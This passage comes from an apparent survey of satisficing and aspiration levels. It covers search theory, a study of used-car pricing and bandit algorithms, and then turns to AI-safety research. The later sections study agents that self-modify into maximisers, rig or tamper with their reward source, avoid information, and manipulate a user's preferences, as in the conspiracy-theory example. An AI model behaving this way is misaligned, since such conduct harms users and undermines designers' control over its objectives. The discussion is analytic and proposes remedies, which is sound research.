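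Lehrer and Li also review conditions for searchers who see every offer. In 1996, Bikhchandani and Sharma required that an offer below the best so far never raise the probability of anything better. If that probability also depends only on how many offers the searcher has seen, her cutoff does too, and she can write down all her cutoffs in advance. Dirichlet beliefs meet both requirements. A searcher who thinks that offers follow a bell curve with an unknown average may not be able to do this, because one very high offer can raise her estimate of all the others.

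These results assume that the searcher can assign probabilities to the possible distributions. In the secretary problem, which Artinger and colleagues review, she knows only how many candidates there are and how each one ranks among those seen so far, and she can't go back to one she has rejected. To have the best chance of choosing the top candidate, she should reject about the first 37%, then take the next one who is better than all of them. This rule is also contingent, because she decides in advance how the early candidates will set her aspiration level.

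### How used-car dealers lower their prices

Sellers face the same problem when they don't know what buyers will pay. In *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016) tracked the advertised prices of two BMW models on a German website for 15 months and recorded complete price histories for 16,356 cars from 628 dealers. They compared each car with others that matched it on 27 attributes, including mileage and warranty, and interviewed 55 dealers.

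On average, a dealer's first price was slightly below the midpoint between the cheapest and most expensive matching cars. Dealers who changed their prices waited 33 days on average and then cut them by 3.4%, and 97% of all changes were cuts. About half the dealers held each price for roughly the same time. Another 27% waited longest before the first cut, and 19% never changed a price. *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market* (2025), the published version of the study, puts the share of dealers who use an aspiration-level rule at 97%. That matches these three groups combined, so it seems to include the dealers who never changed a price.

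For a dealer who does cut the price, the rule sets a lower aspiration level if there is no sale after 33 days. A month without a sale is stronger evidence that the price is too high than a day without one, especially where many customers pass through. Dealers tended to wait less in densely populated regions and where they had more competitors, but all the local and business characteristics in the study together explained less than 8% of the variation in waiting times.

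Most of these dealers don't fix the whole rule in advance. In the interviews, 88% said they reconsider prices at fixed intervals, but only 30% settle the size of the cut when they set the first price. The other 70% consult online prices or market surveys before deciding on the cut. Artinger and colleagues, in a later review, describe the cut as usually predetermined, which doesn't fit these answers. A dealer who consults the market still has a contingent rule if he has a settled method for turning market prices into a cut, but if he decides by feel, he has committed only to when he will reconsider the price.

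To judge how well the dealers do, Artinger and Gigerenzer compared their estimated profits with those from Hal Varian's 1980 optimising model. In that model some customers compare every price and others don't, so sellers do best by setting prices at random within a range. The model correctly predicts that the average price and the differences between prices both increase with the number of matching cars. But the dealers don't randomise, and their estimated profit was 18%, against 7% for Varian's strategy.

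This evidence for simple rules is weaker than it may seem. The estimates treat the last advertised price as the sale price and rely on a rough figure for the most that anyone would pay. Varian's sellers also know the demand they face, which a real dealer has to discover. A harder test would compare the simple rules with a pricing method that re-estimates demand as cars sell or fail to sell, which Artinger and Gigerenzer leave to future research.

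### The buyer who waits for the next cut

A schedule of cuts also gives customers a reason to wait. Take an invented car that costs €25,000 today and will cost €24,150 in 33 days if nobody buys it, which matches the average cut and waiting time in the study. A buyer values it at €26,000 and loses €10 for each day without a car. If he buys today, he gains €1,000. If he waits and the car is still there, he gains

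26,000 − 24,150 − 330 = 1,520.

The dealer receives €850 less from a customer who would have paid the full price.

Other customers partly protect the dealer, because a buyer who waits may lose the car. If someone else buys it first with probability *q*, waiting yields (1 − *q*) × 1,850 − 330, which exceeds 1,000 only if *q* is below about 0.28. Half the cars in the study were gone within 21 days, so waiting a month for a newly listed car would usually be a mistake. But a buyer who arrives the day before a price cut should wait unless the chance of losing the car overnight is above 45%.

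This isn't strictly a money pump, since the dealer sells the car once and may still make a profit. It would become one if he also bought cars at his current price. A trader could sell him an identical car for €25,000 just before the cut and buy it back for €24,150 just after, leaving the dealer with the same stock and €850 less.

The buyer's decision depends on how much he expects the price to fall on average, so making the cut less predictable doesn't change his decision if the average stays the same. If the price is equally likely to stay at €25,000 or drop by €1,700, he still expects to gain €1,520 by waiting. But if the dealer will check the market on day 33 and is as likely to raise the price by €850 as to lower it by €850, the buyer expects to gain only €670 by waiting, so he should buy today.

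A customer waiting for a particular car can predict a price cut even if the dealer learns correctly from the evidence, so that his estimate of demand is a martingale and has no predictable drift. Suppose demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a car sells within a month with probability 0.8 if demand is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. If the car sells, the dealer's probability that demand is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.2. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. But the waiting customer can buy the car only if it hasn't sold, and in that case the dealer has become more pessimistic and cuts the price in response to the new information.

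Waiting also makes refusals less reliable as evidence. If a customer who would pay €25,000 decides to come back later, the dealer wrongly concludes that the price is too high. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* analyses a seller who tries to learn from refusals when buyers know that he is learning. Buyers with a low valuation may reject even a low price to show the seller that they won't pay much. The seller often does best to set prices that reveal nothing useful.

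Riley and Zeckhauser, in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, consider a seller who can commit to a contingent pricing strategy before meeting any buyers. They find that he should quote each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it price, even if he is still learning what buyers will pay. He can use what he learns from a refusal to set the next buyer's price, but the buyer who refused gets no second offer and so gains nothing by holding out. The seller needs to commit in advance because he will be tempted to offer a lower price to a buyer who refuses. A dealer who advertises online has a further difficulty because customers who decided to wait can also see when he lowers the price for new ones.

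## An aspiration level that learns from the best results so far

Unlike the Bayesian shoppers, who began with probabilities for the markets they might be in, the agent in *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) has only its own past results to go on. It chooses repeatedly among a finite number of options, each of which pays a random amount from a fixed but unknown distribution. The model comes from case-based decision theory, which Gilboa and Schmeidler developed for people who can't list the possible states of the world, let alone say how likely each one is.

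Before round *t*, the agent gives option *i* the score

*U<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*x<sub>j</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*) = *n<sub>i</sub>* × (*m<sub>i</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*),

where the sum runs over the past rounds *j* in which it chose *i*. Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the payoff in round *j*, *H<sub>t</sub>* is the current aspiration level, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the agent has chosen *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the average payoff from *i* so far. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

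An untried option scores 0, as if it were exactly good enough. While some option has a positive score, the agent chooses one it has already tried. When everything it has tried scores below 0, it tries something new. Once it has tried every option and all of them fall short, it keeps switching between them, like the agent of Shinriki and colleagues with its level frozen at 1.0. The two choice rules are the same, because dividing every score by the total number of trials doesn't change their order.

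### Realistic and ambitious

Gilboa and Schmeidler call a rule for adjusting the level "realistic" if the new level is a weighted average of the old level and the best average result so far:

*H<sub>t</sub>* = α*H*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − α)*M<sub>t</sub>*.

*M<sub>t</sub>* is the highest average payoff among the options tried so far, and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

A rule can be "ambitious" in two ways. The level may start high, or the agent may skip the averaging in certain rounds and set its level at *M<sub>t</sub>* + *h*, where *h* is a fixed positive amount. These raises never stop, but the share of rounds with a raise tends to zero. If a designer fixes α, *h*, the starting level and the schedule of raises beforehand, the result is a contingent rule, because the history of choices and payoffs then determines every later level.

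In this invented example, option A always gives a reward of 40 and option B always gives 60, but the agent doesn't know this. Its aspiration level starts at 20, and α is ½. In rounds 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on, it raises the level to 10 above the best average so far.

| Round | Level | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | A (the scores tie) |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 0 | A |
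| 3 | 35 | 10 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 50 (raised) | −30 | 0 | B |
| 5 | 55 | −45 | 5 | B |
| 6 | 57.5 | −52.5 | 5 | B |
| 16 | 70 (raised) | −90 | −120 | A |
| 17 | 65 | −100 | −60 | B |

Without the raise in round 4, the agent would have stayed with A. By round 16 it has chosen B twelve times and A only three times, so the new raise lowers B's score more than A's, and the agent goes back to A for one round. The raise in round 64 sends it back to A for three rounds, and the one in round 256 for four. Even so, A's share of the choices falls from 4 of the first 16 to 11 of the first 259.

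Anyone who knows the schedule can predict when the agent will take 40 instead of 60. The owner of A could charge more in just those rounds, since the agent chooses based on past results. The total loss grows without limit, but the average loss per round tends to zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

Gilboa and Schmeidler's first theorem concerns an agent that is realistic and starts high. For any set of payoff distributions with finite variance, any α, and any small probability ε, there is a level *H*<sub>0</sub> such that an agent that starts at *H*<sub>0</sub> or above will, with probability at least 1 − ε, choose options with the highest expected payoff in a share of rounds that tends to 1.

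The second theorem concerns an agent that keeps raising its aspiration level and is realistic between raises. The share of best choices tends to 1 with probability 1 for every set of distributions, every α, every starting level, every positive *h* and every schedule of raises that never ends but becomes sparse enough. This is much more useful to a designer than the first theorem, because one rule works for all distributions. Under the first theorem, how high the starting level must be depends on the distributions, which nobody knows in advance.

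The idea behind both proofs is easiest to see when each option has a fixed payoff. If the level starts very high, all options fall short by nearly the same amount at first, so the agent tries them about equally often. As the level sinks towards the highest payoff found, the best option's shortfall shrinks to zero, while every other option's shortfall stays above some fixed amount. Each further trial of an inferior option therefore removes a substantial part of that option's score, while a trial of the best option barely lowers its score, so the agent comes to choose mostly the best option.

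An agent that starts with a low aspiration level may keep choosing an inferior option. But each time the level is raised, an option the agent has chosen *n* times scores −*hn* or worse. As *n* grows, that score eventually falls below the score of any option the agent has neglected, so the agent returns to every option infinitely often. Between raises, the level settles near the best payoff, as before. If payoffs are random, the agent also has to try each option often enough for the option's average payoff to be reliable.

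This last requirement can make the first theorem very demanding. In the proof, the starting level must exceed the lowest likely payoff by more than

2 × (1/α)<sup>2*nK*</sup>

times the range of likely payoffs, where *n* is now the number of options and *K* is the number of trials each one needs. With two options and ten trials each, that is about three times the range if α is 0.99, but about two trillion times the range if α is ½. A lower start may well be enough in practice. Still, a level that adjusts quickly must start very high if it is to stay out of reach until the agent has looked around.

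### If one property is missing

A realistic agent without ambition may stay with an inferior option forever. If the agent in the table had no ambition, its level would climb towards 40, A's score would remain positive, and the agent would never try B. Its long-run choice would depend on which option it happened to pick first.

An ambitious agent without realism never settles on one option. With the level fixed at 100, A falls short by 60 and B by 40, and the agent keeps the two scores roughly equal by choosing A 40% of the time and B 60%. It averages 52, which is 8 less per round than if it always chose B. With the level fixed at 1,000, it would choose each option about half the time.

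Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent chooses by total scores but adjusts its aspiration level by averages, which may look inconsistent. They compare the agent to someone who recommends the best restaurant in town to a guest but eats elsewhere herself because she was there yesterday. If the agent also chose by averages, it might never return to a good option whose first few results were unlucky.

The agent must also judge all its old results by the current level, as it does in the formula. If it instead recorded each result as a surplus or shortfall at the time and never revised the record, one early trial when the level was very high could make it avoid the best option permanently. The first theorem then fails, although the second still holds.

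Shinriki and colleagues tested another way to combine realism and ambition. For each option other than the current leader, their agent calculates a level above the leader's average, by a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates that the option is worse. The agent then adopts either the highest of these levels or its original level, whichever is lower. If the leader averages 0.6 and its only rival averages 0.4 after 10 trials, the formula gives 0.76. If the rival still averages 0.4 after 50 trials, it gives 0.604. The agent lowers its level in response to evidence and doesn't need a schedule of raises, but unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, this one has not been proven to find the best option.

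### Options that resemble one another

A seller who tries a price of $20 also learns something about $20.01. Case-based decision theory represents this with a similarity function, which counts each result towards the scores of similar options too. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* (Guerdjikova, 2008) shows that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't in general extend to such problems, although they expected it to. If the similarity function is concave, the agent ends up choosing only "corner" options, such as the lowest and highest possible prices.

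This follows from how the scores work. Suppose prices run from 0 to 1, the similarity of two prices is 1 minus the distance between them, and the seller's first price is 0.5. If the result falls short of her aspiration level, it counts fully against 0.5 but only half as much against 0 and 1, so she tries one of the ends next. More generally, as long as every result falls short, each one subtracts a concave function from the scores, so the total is convex and therefore highest at an end of the interval. A seller whose best price is in the middle will miss it.

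In an earlier version, *A Note on Case-Based Optimization with a Non-Degenerate Similarity Function*, Guerdjikova (2004) adds that the agent settles on the best of the corner options. The later paper restores the optimality result by using similarity functions with convex regions and changing the adjustment rule. A sufficiently convex function brings the agent arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. So the guarantee depends on both how the agent generalises and how it sets its aspiration level.

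### Keeping a threshold that may be out of reach

Where Gilboa and Schmeidler's second theorem applies, an agent following a rule fixed in advance can learn everything that matters about feasibility, but its ambition is no longer limited. In the long run, it chooses options that maximise expected utility in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider this an advantage, since it suggests how people might learn to choose optimally. It is a drawback for a designer who wanted an agent that stops at "good enough", because the agent still ends up maximising, only later.

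Research on bandit problems, which are repeated choices of this kind, offers a way to keep the threshold fixed and still cope if it turns out to be unachievable. For a threshold *S*, an algorithm's satisficing regret is

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> max{*S* − *r*(*A<sub>t</sub>*), 0},

where *r*(*A<sub>t</sub>*) is the mean payoff of the option chosen in round *t*. Every shortfall counts, and a surplus in one round can't make up for a shortfall in another. With a threshold of 50, each choice of A in the example costs 10 and each choice of B costs nothing.

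*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) indicates that satisficing regret can stay below a fixed bound however long the problem lasts, because a satisficer needs only one option that is good enough. A maximiser has to keep checking whether another option is better, so its expected regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The agent that keeps raising its aspiration level loses the satisficer's advantage because it returns to every option infinitely often.

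Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give an algorithm that works whether or not the threshold is reachable, without being told which. It proceeds in rounds of testing:

1. It runs an ordinary maximising algorithm for a while and picks one of that algorithm's choices at random as a candidate.
2. It tries the candidate a set number of times.
3. It keeps using the candidate as long as a cautious estimate of its mean payoff (the lower end of a confidence interval) is at least *S*. If the estimate drops below *S*, it starts again with a longer search.

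Suppose there are *K* options and *T* choices to make, and the best option's mean payoff exceeds the threshold by Δ. The expected satisficing regret is then at most about *K*/Δ, apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't grow with *T*. Feng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound in general by more than logarithmic factors. If no option reaches the threshold, the expected ordinary regret is at most about √(*KT*), again apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per choice tends to zero as *T* grows.

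These are averages, and the probability that a single run has a very large satisficing regret is higher than one would like. A modified version with shorter searches and wider confidence intervals makes large regrets much rarer and still keeps the average bounded.

Resource limits make the problem harder, since a retailer who aims for a certain level of service may run out of money by ordering too much early on. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, therefore test mixtures of options and hold back part of the budget, because a mixture that stays within budget on average can still exhaust it through bad luck. Satisficing regret stays bounded if some mixture within budget reaches the threshold, and otherwise ordinary regret grows more slowly than *T*. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026)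 studies the choice of radio beams and data rates for several users. It gives a bound of order (log *T*)<sup>2</sup> on ordinary regret when the target is unreachable, which grows more slowly than √*T* but relies on a clear gap between the best assignment and the rest.

All these guarantees assume that the payoff distributions don't change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that a single change at an unknown time is enough to lose the fixed bound, even if some option exceeds the threshold both before and after it. With *L* stable periods, where *L* is at least 2, the best achievable satisficing regret is of order *L* log *T*. An agent that knows when the changes will come can restart at each one and keep its regret proportional to *L*. A fixed bound is also possible if one option is always good enough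 and no good option ever becomes inadequate.

A fixed threshold limits what the agent needs to look for only if the threshold is reachable. If it isn't, the guarantee compares the agent with the best option, so the agent has to behave more and more like a maximiser. Satisficing regret also doesn't discourage excess, because an agent that always chose the best option would have no satisficing regret whenever the threshold was reachable.

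### Do satisficers want to become maximisers?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an agent able to modify itself might abandon satisficing. The agent is content when its expected utility reaches a certain level, such as nine paperclips. A maximiser of the same utility function can expect at least as much utility, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So if becoming a maximiser is easier than working out a detailed plan, the agent may reach its level that way.

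One commenter asked why an agent whose prospects already met its threshold would bother to become a maximiser. Armstrong answered that becoming one would also meet the threshold. This shows only that the agent's rule permits the change, not that it favours it, though for a designer that may be bad enough.

Another commenter described a case where the agent does have a positive reason to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will refuse the nine and can expect nine overall, which meets her target.

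Sally makes the same mistake as the agent that applied its target of 50 separately to the rich and poor states. If she chose a whole policy in advance and kept to it, she could simply plan to refuse the nine, without rewriting herself. Armstrong concluded that an agent that reasons in this updateless way would behave like a maximiser anyway. But that happens here only because nine is the highest expected result Sally can achieve. If her target were 8.7, she could refuse the nine with probability 0.4 and average

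½ × 8 + ½ × 9.4 = 8.7.

As one reply points out, an updateless satisficer can still use its original tie-breaking rule whenever several policies meet the target.

Several commenters proposed a cap on utility instead. An agent that values min(paperclips, 9) gains nothing from a tenth paperclip. It would turn down a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, which the original satisficer would accept because the expected number is 10. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He made a similar objection to an agent that wants exactly nine paperclips, because it might take over the universe to keep checking that it had nine.

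Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because its adjustment rule already leads it to maximise. A designer could cap the aspiration level or the payoffs, with different effects. Suppose three options always pay 40, 60 and 90, and the level is capped at 50. An agent that finds the 60 first will stay with it and never discover the 90. But if it has tried each once, their scores at a level of 50 are 10 and 40, so it prefers the 90. If no option reaches 50, the agent will still search for the best one.

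If payoffs are capped at 50, the agent no longer prefers 90 to 60 and pursues reliability instead. If one option yields 50 with probability 0.99, another yields 50 with probability 0.999, and both yield nothing otherwise, the second theorem implies that the agent will end up choosing the more reliable one almost always. This is a mild form of Armstrong's worry about endless checking. Capping the aspiration level at 49 as well would let the agent stop at either option.

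Together, the two caps answer the objection about certainty when 49 is achievable, but neither stops the agent from turning into a maximiser, because a result above the level is still acceptable. An upper limit on the acceptable expected total, like the one in Dima and colleagues' agents, rules out maximising that total, but it doesn't limit quantities that the designer left out. One commenter thought the real danger was that a satisficer might build a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper could continue after the satisficer had enough. A limit on paperclips wouldn't prevent that unless it also covered the resources.

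## When the agent can influence its own aspiration level

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent influences its aspiration level whenever it tries an option, because the level follows the best average it has found. But it chooses by past results alone and doesn't consider how a choice will affect the level. An agent that plans ahead may notice that it can become satisfied by lowering its level instead of achieving more. It can do this if its rule is influenceable, meaning that the level depends on the agent's actions and not only on facts about the world.

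### Paying for a lenient assessor

In this invented example, an agent can produce 50 units, and an assessor decides how many are enough. If the agent ends up with *x* units and the level is τ, its satisfaction is

min(*x*, τ) / τ,

which is the fraction of the level it has reached, up to a maximum of 1. A strict assessor sets the level at 60 and a lenient one sets it at 20. The agent will face the strict assessor unless it pays 31 units to face the lenient one.

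| Choice | Units left | Satisfaction at level 60 | Satisfaction at level 20 | Level that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 | 0.83 | 1 | 60 |
| Pay 31 | 19 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 20 |

The agent compares 0.83 with 0.95 and pays. The choice is dominated because 50 units are better than 19 at either aspiration level. The agent would have paid up to 33 units.

Yet the agent fixed its rule in advance, which was to use the level of whichever assessor it faces. It judges complete histories, planned the payment from the start, and never wants to change the plan. Judging complete histories stopped the trader with the notices from pumping the agent, but only on the assumption that the agent's trades didn't affect the notices. A preference for more units when satisfaction is equal doesn't help either, because the satisfaction levels here, 0.83 and 0.95, aren't equal.

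### Learning what to want

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a more general problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while already pursuing it. A reward function *R* gives a score to each complete history *h* of actions and observations. A learning process ρ assigns a probability to each reward function after each complete history. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

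Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | π) Σ<sub>*R*</sub> P(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*(*h*).

A contingent aspiration rule *r* is a special case. Let *S*<sub>τ</sub> be the reward function that measures satisfaction at level τ. After history *h*, the rule gives probability 1 to *S*<sub>*r*(*h*)</sub>, so the agent maximises its expected satisfaction at level *r*(*h*).

The paper's running example is a child who chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. The reward function for bankers, *R*<sub>B</sub>, gives a reward of 10, and the one for doctors, *R*<sub>D</sub>, gives 1, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that banking is the easier career. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on its prior ξ, which gives the probability of each environment μ. An environment is a pair of answers, the one the mother would give and the one the father would give.

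Suppose the parents always agree, and are equally likely to favour either career. Then there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can discover it by asking either parent. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a distribution η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every complete history

P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(*R* | η, μ) P(μ | *h*, ξ).

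The agent's actions affect what it finds out about the environment, but not what the environment implies about the reward.

Now suppose the child is certain that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. This process is riggable. To define the term, let *e*(*h*) be the average reward function after a complete history, Σ<sub>*R*</sub> P(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*. The process is unriggable if, after every partial history *h<sub>m</sub>*, the sum

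Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | *h<sub>m</sub>*, π, ξ) *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π, and otherwise it is riggable. For the child who is certain, the sum is *R*<sub>B</sub> if it asks the mother and *R*<sub>D</sub> if it asks the father.

If each parent independently has an even chance of giving either answer, the process is unriggable, because the sum is ½*R*<sub>B</sub> + ½*R*<sub>D</sub> whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because no fact settles whether *R*<sub>B</sub> or *R*<sub>D</sub> is right. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of *R*<sub>B</sub>, whatever the father would have said, so *R*<sub>B</sub> would have to be right there. But a child who asks the father becomes certain of *R*<sub>D</sub> in the same way, so *R*<sub>D</sub> would also have to be right in that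 environment, and they can't both be.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that an agent can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. In an unriggable process, the average reward function is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value whatever the agent does.

The two assessors make the agent's rule riggable, because the agent can pay to replace *S*<sub>60</sub> with *S*<sub>20</sub>. Paying is also what Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty, which means choosing a policy that is sure to do worse than another by every reward function the process could select. In their version, asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career it pursues. A child who is certain of the answers still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father.

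Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that every riggable process can be given different reward functions, mixed in the same way, for which the best policy does make one. Riggability is therefore a flaw in the rule even when the agent behaves well. If the lenient assessor charged 40 units, the agent would refuse because 10 units would leave it only half satisfied, but its rule would be just as riggable.

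### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it makes the swap. But after the swap it is rewarded if its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

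An agent can use the same trick with aspiration levels. Suppose the world is equally likely to be rich or poor, and the agent's target is 60 in the rich state and 20 in the poor one. The agent can produce only 50 in the rich state and 10 in the poor one, so it misses both targets. If it can swap the targets before it learns the state, it will need only 20 in the rich state, and its chance of success rises from 0 to ½. The swap does not change the average reward function, which is ½*S*<sub>60</sub> + ½*S*<sub>20</sub>, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. But the designer presumably intended the higher target for the rich state, and the swap moves it to the poor one.

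Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that an unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one if the set of environments is large enough. More precisely, their Theorem 4 shows how to construct a new prior and a new, uninfluenceable process that give the same probabilities for observations and the same average reward function after every history. An agent would behave identically under both. For the parents who answer independently, the construction gives these reward functions:

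- ³⁄₂*R*<sub>B</sub> − ½*R*<sub>D</sub> if both would say "banker";
- ³⁄₂*R*<sub>D</sub> − ½*R*<sub>B</sub> if both would say "doctor";
- ½*R*<sub>B</sub> + ½*R*<sub>D</sub> if they would disagree.

After the mother says "banker", the child thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the two reward functions is *R*<sub>B</sub>, as it should be.

This equivalence offers limited reassurance. The agent behaves as if it were learning a fact, but that fact may not be about how much is enough. Suppose two assessors are each independently strict or lenient with equal probability, and the agent chooses between them. If both are lenient, the constructed reward function is ³⁄₂*S*<sub>20</sub> − ½*S*<sub>60</sub>. With satisfaction measured by min(*x*, τ)/τ, this reaches 4/3 at 20 units and falls to 1 at 60, so the agent would like 60 units less than 20. No aspiration level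 produces that preference, because satisfaction never falls as the number of units rises.

It also matters that the martingale is the average reward function and not the level itself. Suppose the agent with 50 units can choose an assessor who always sets the level at 40, or one who sets it at 20 or 60 with equal probability. The expected level is 40 in both cases. The predictable assessor leaves the agent fully satisfied, whereas the other gives it an expected satisfaction of

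½ × 1 + ½ × 0.83 = 0.92.

The agent would give up 13 units to have the predictable assessor, since 37 units are still 0.925 of 40. A designer who checks only that the aspiration level has no predictable drift would miss this. Heitzig's agents avoid the problem because they aim for an exact average total rather than maximising satisfaction.

### Leaving the report unread

An agent that would give something up for a predictable level would be doing so to avoid information. It may also refuse information that is free and useful. Suppose it can produce 50 units by its present method, and its level is 60 but rises to 100 if it learns that others produce 100. A free report may describe how the others do it. The agent could produce 80 units by their method, because its equipment is worse than theirs.

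If the agent doesn't read the report, its satisfaction is 50/60, or 0.83. If it reads the report and finds the method, its satisfaction is 80/100, or 0.80. If the report is useless, reading it leaves the agent's satisfaction at 0.83. So the agent refuses to read the report, however likely the report is to help, even though 80 units are better than 50 at either aspiration level, 60 or 100. An agent with a fixed level would never turn down free information, because it could always ignore what it read.

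The agent refuses to read the report because doing so would raise its level by a larger proportion than its output. If the level had risen only to 90, the agent would have read the report and been 0.89 satisfied. A rule that compares the agent with what it can achieve itself is therefore safer in this respect than one that compares it with the best in the field. But even under that rule, the agent might avoid learning if learning used up a little of its output. Suppose it can produce 50 and its level is the most it knows it could produce, also 50. If discovering a way to produce 100 uses up 1 unit, the agent is left with 99 against a level of 100, and its satisfaction falls from 1 to 0.99.

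### The level that would have applied anyway

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. Instead of learning from what happens, the agent asks what it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy π<sub>0</sub>. In each environment, a reward function has the probability

P(*R* | η, μ) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h* | π<sub>0</sub>, μ) P(*R* | *h*, ρ).

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the process is uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour can write its own and put it there. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by changing the contents.

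They tested the remedy in a simulated grid of four squares by three. Money lies one step north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Taking the money is worth 10 to a banker, taking the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked either parent gives both careers equal weight. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the right career for the counterfactual agent is the one she would name. Both agents learned by trial and error, over 1,000 runs for each set-up.

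| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
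| Always the same | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward function doesn't become *R*<sub>B</sub> until it has asked. In the second, it behaves like the agent with the unread report. It stays formally undecided and takes the money, because asking would commit it to medicine.

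The scores in the second and third rows favour the counterfactual agent by design, since the mother's answer counts as correct only because the default policy consults her. The first row is stronger evidence, because the standard agent visits the mother before going to the money, even though going straight to the money is better for both bankers and doctors.

For an aspiration level, the remedy is to use the level the rule would have assigned if the agent had followed the default policy. If the default is to accept the assessor on duty, the level is 60 whatever the agent does. Paying 31 units would only lower the agent's satisfaction from 0.83 to 0.32, so it keeps them. The agent also reads the report, whether or not the default includes reading it. If the default includes reading, the level is 100 whenever the report describes the method, and the agent does better with 80 units than with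 50. If the default is not to read, the level stays at 60, which 80 units would satisfy completely.

However, these two defaults lead to different aspiration levels. With the second, the agent would accept 60 even after learning that 100 is possible. A designer who wants the level to depend on what is achievable has to choose a default policy that gathers evidence.

This remedy requires the agent to estimate what would have happened if events had gone differently, and errors in its model become errors in its aspiration level. Armstrong and colleagues add that terms such as "ask" and "parent" need precise definitions, and that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. So if a user can change the target at any time, the agent has a reason to influence the user. Even if the agent can't influence its aspiration level, it might still tamper with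 the count of units produced that is compared with that level.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the finding that counterfactual evaluation removes an agent's incentive to tamper with the source of its rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, are less optimistic about the case where that source is a person whose preferences change. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two steps.

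Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such situations and find a flaw in each. The one closest to the counterfactual remedy judges the system by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. This stops the system from gaining by changing Bob's standards, but it also rules out judging the system by any improvement it helped bring about in his values. And it doesn't always prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. A system judged by this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

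Another of their objectives accepts a policy only if it scores at least as highly as inaction under every possible reward function. This would permit reading the report but forbid the payment of 31 units, since 19 is worse than 50 at both levels. The condition can be too strict when standards conflict. In Bob's case, only inaction satisfies it.

### Next year's target

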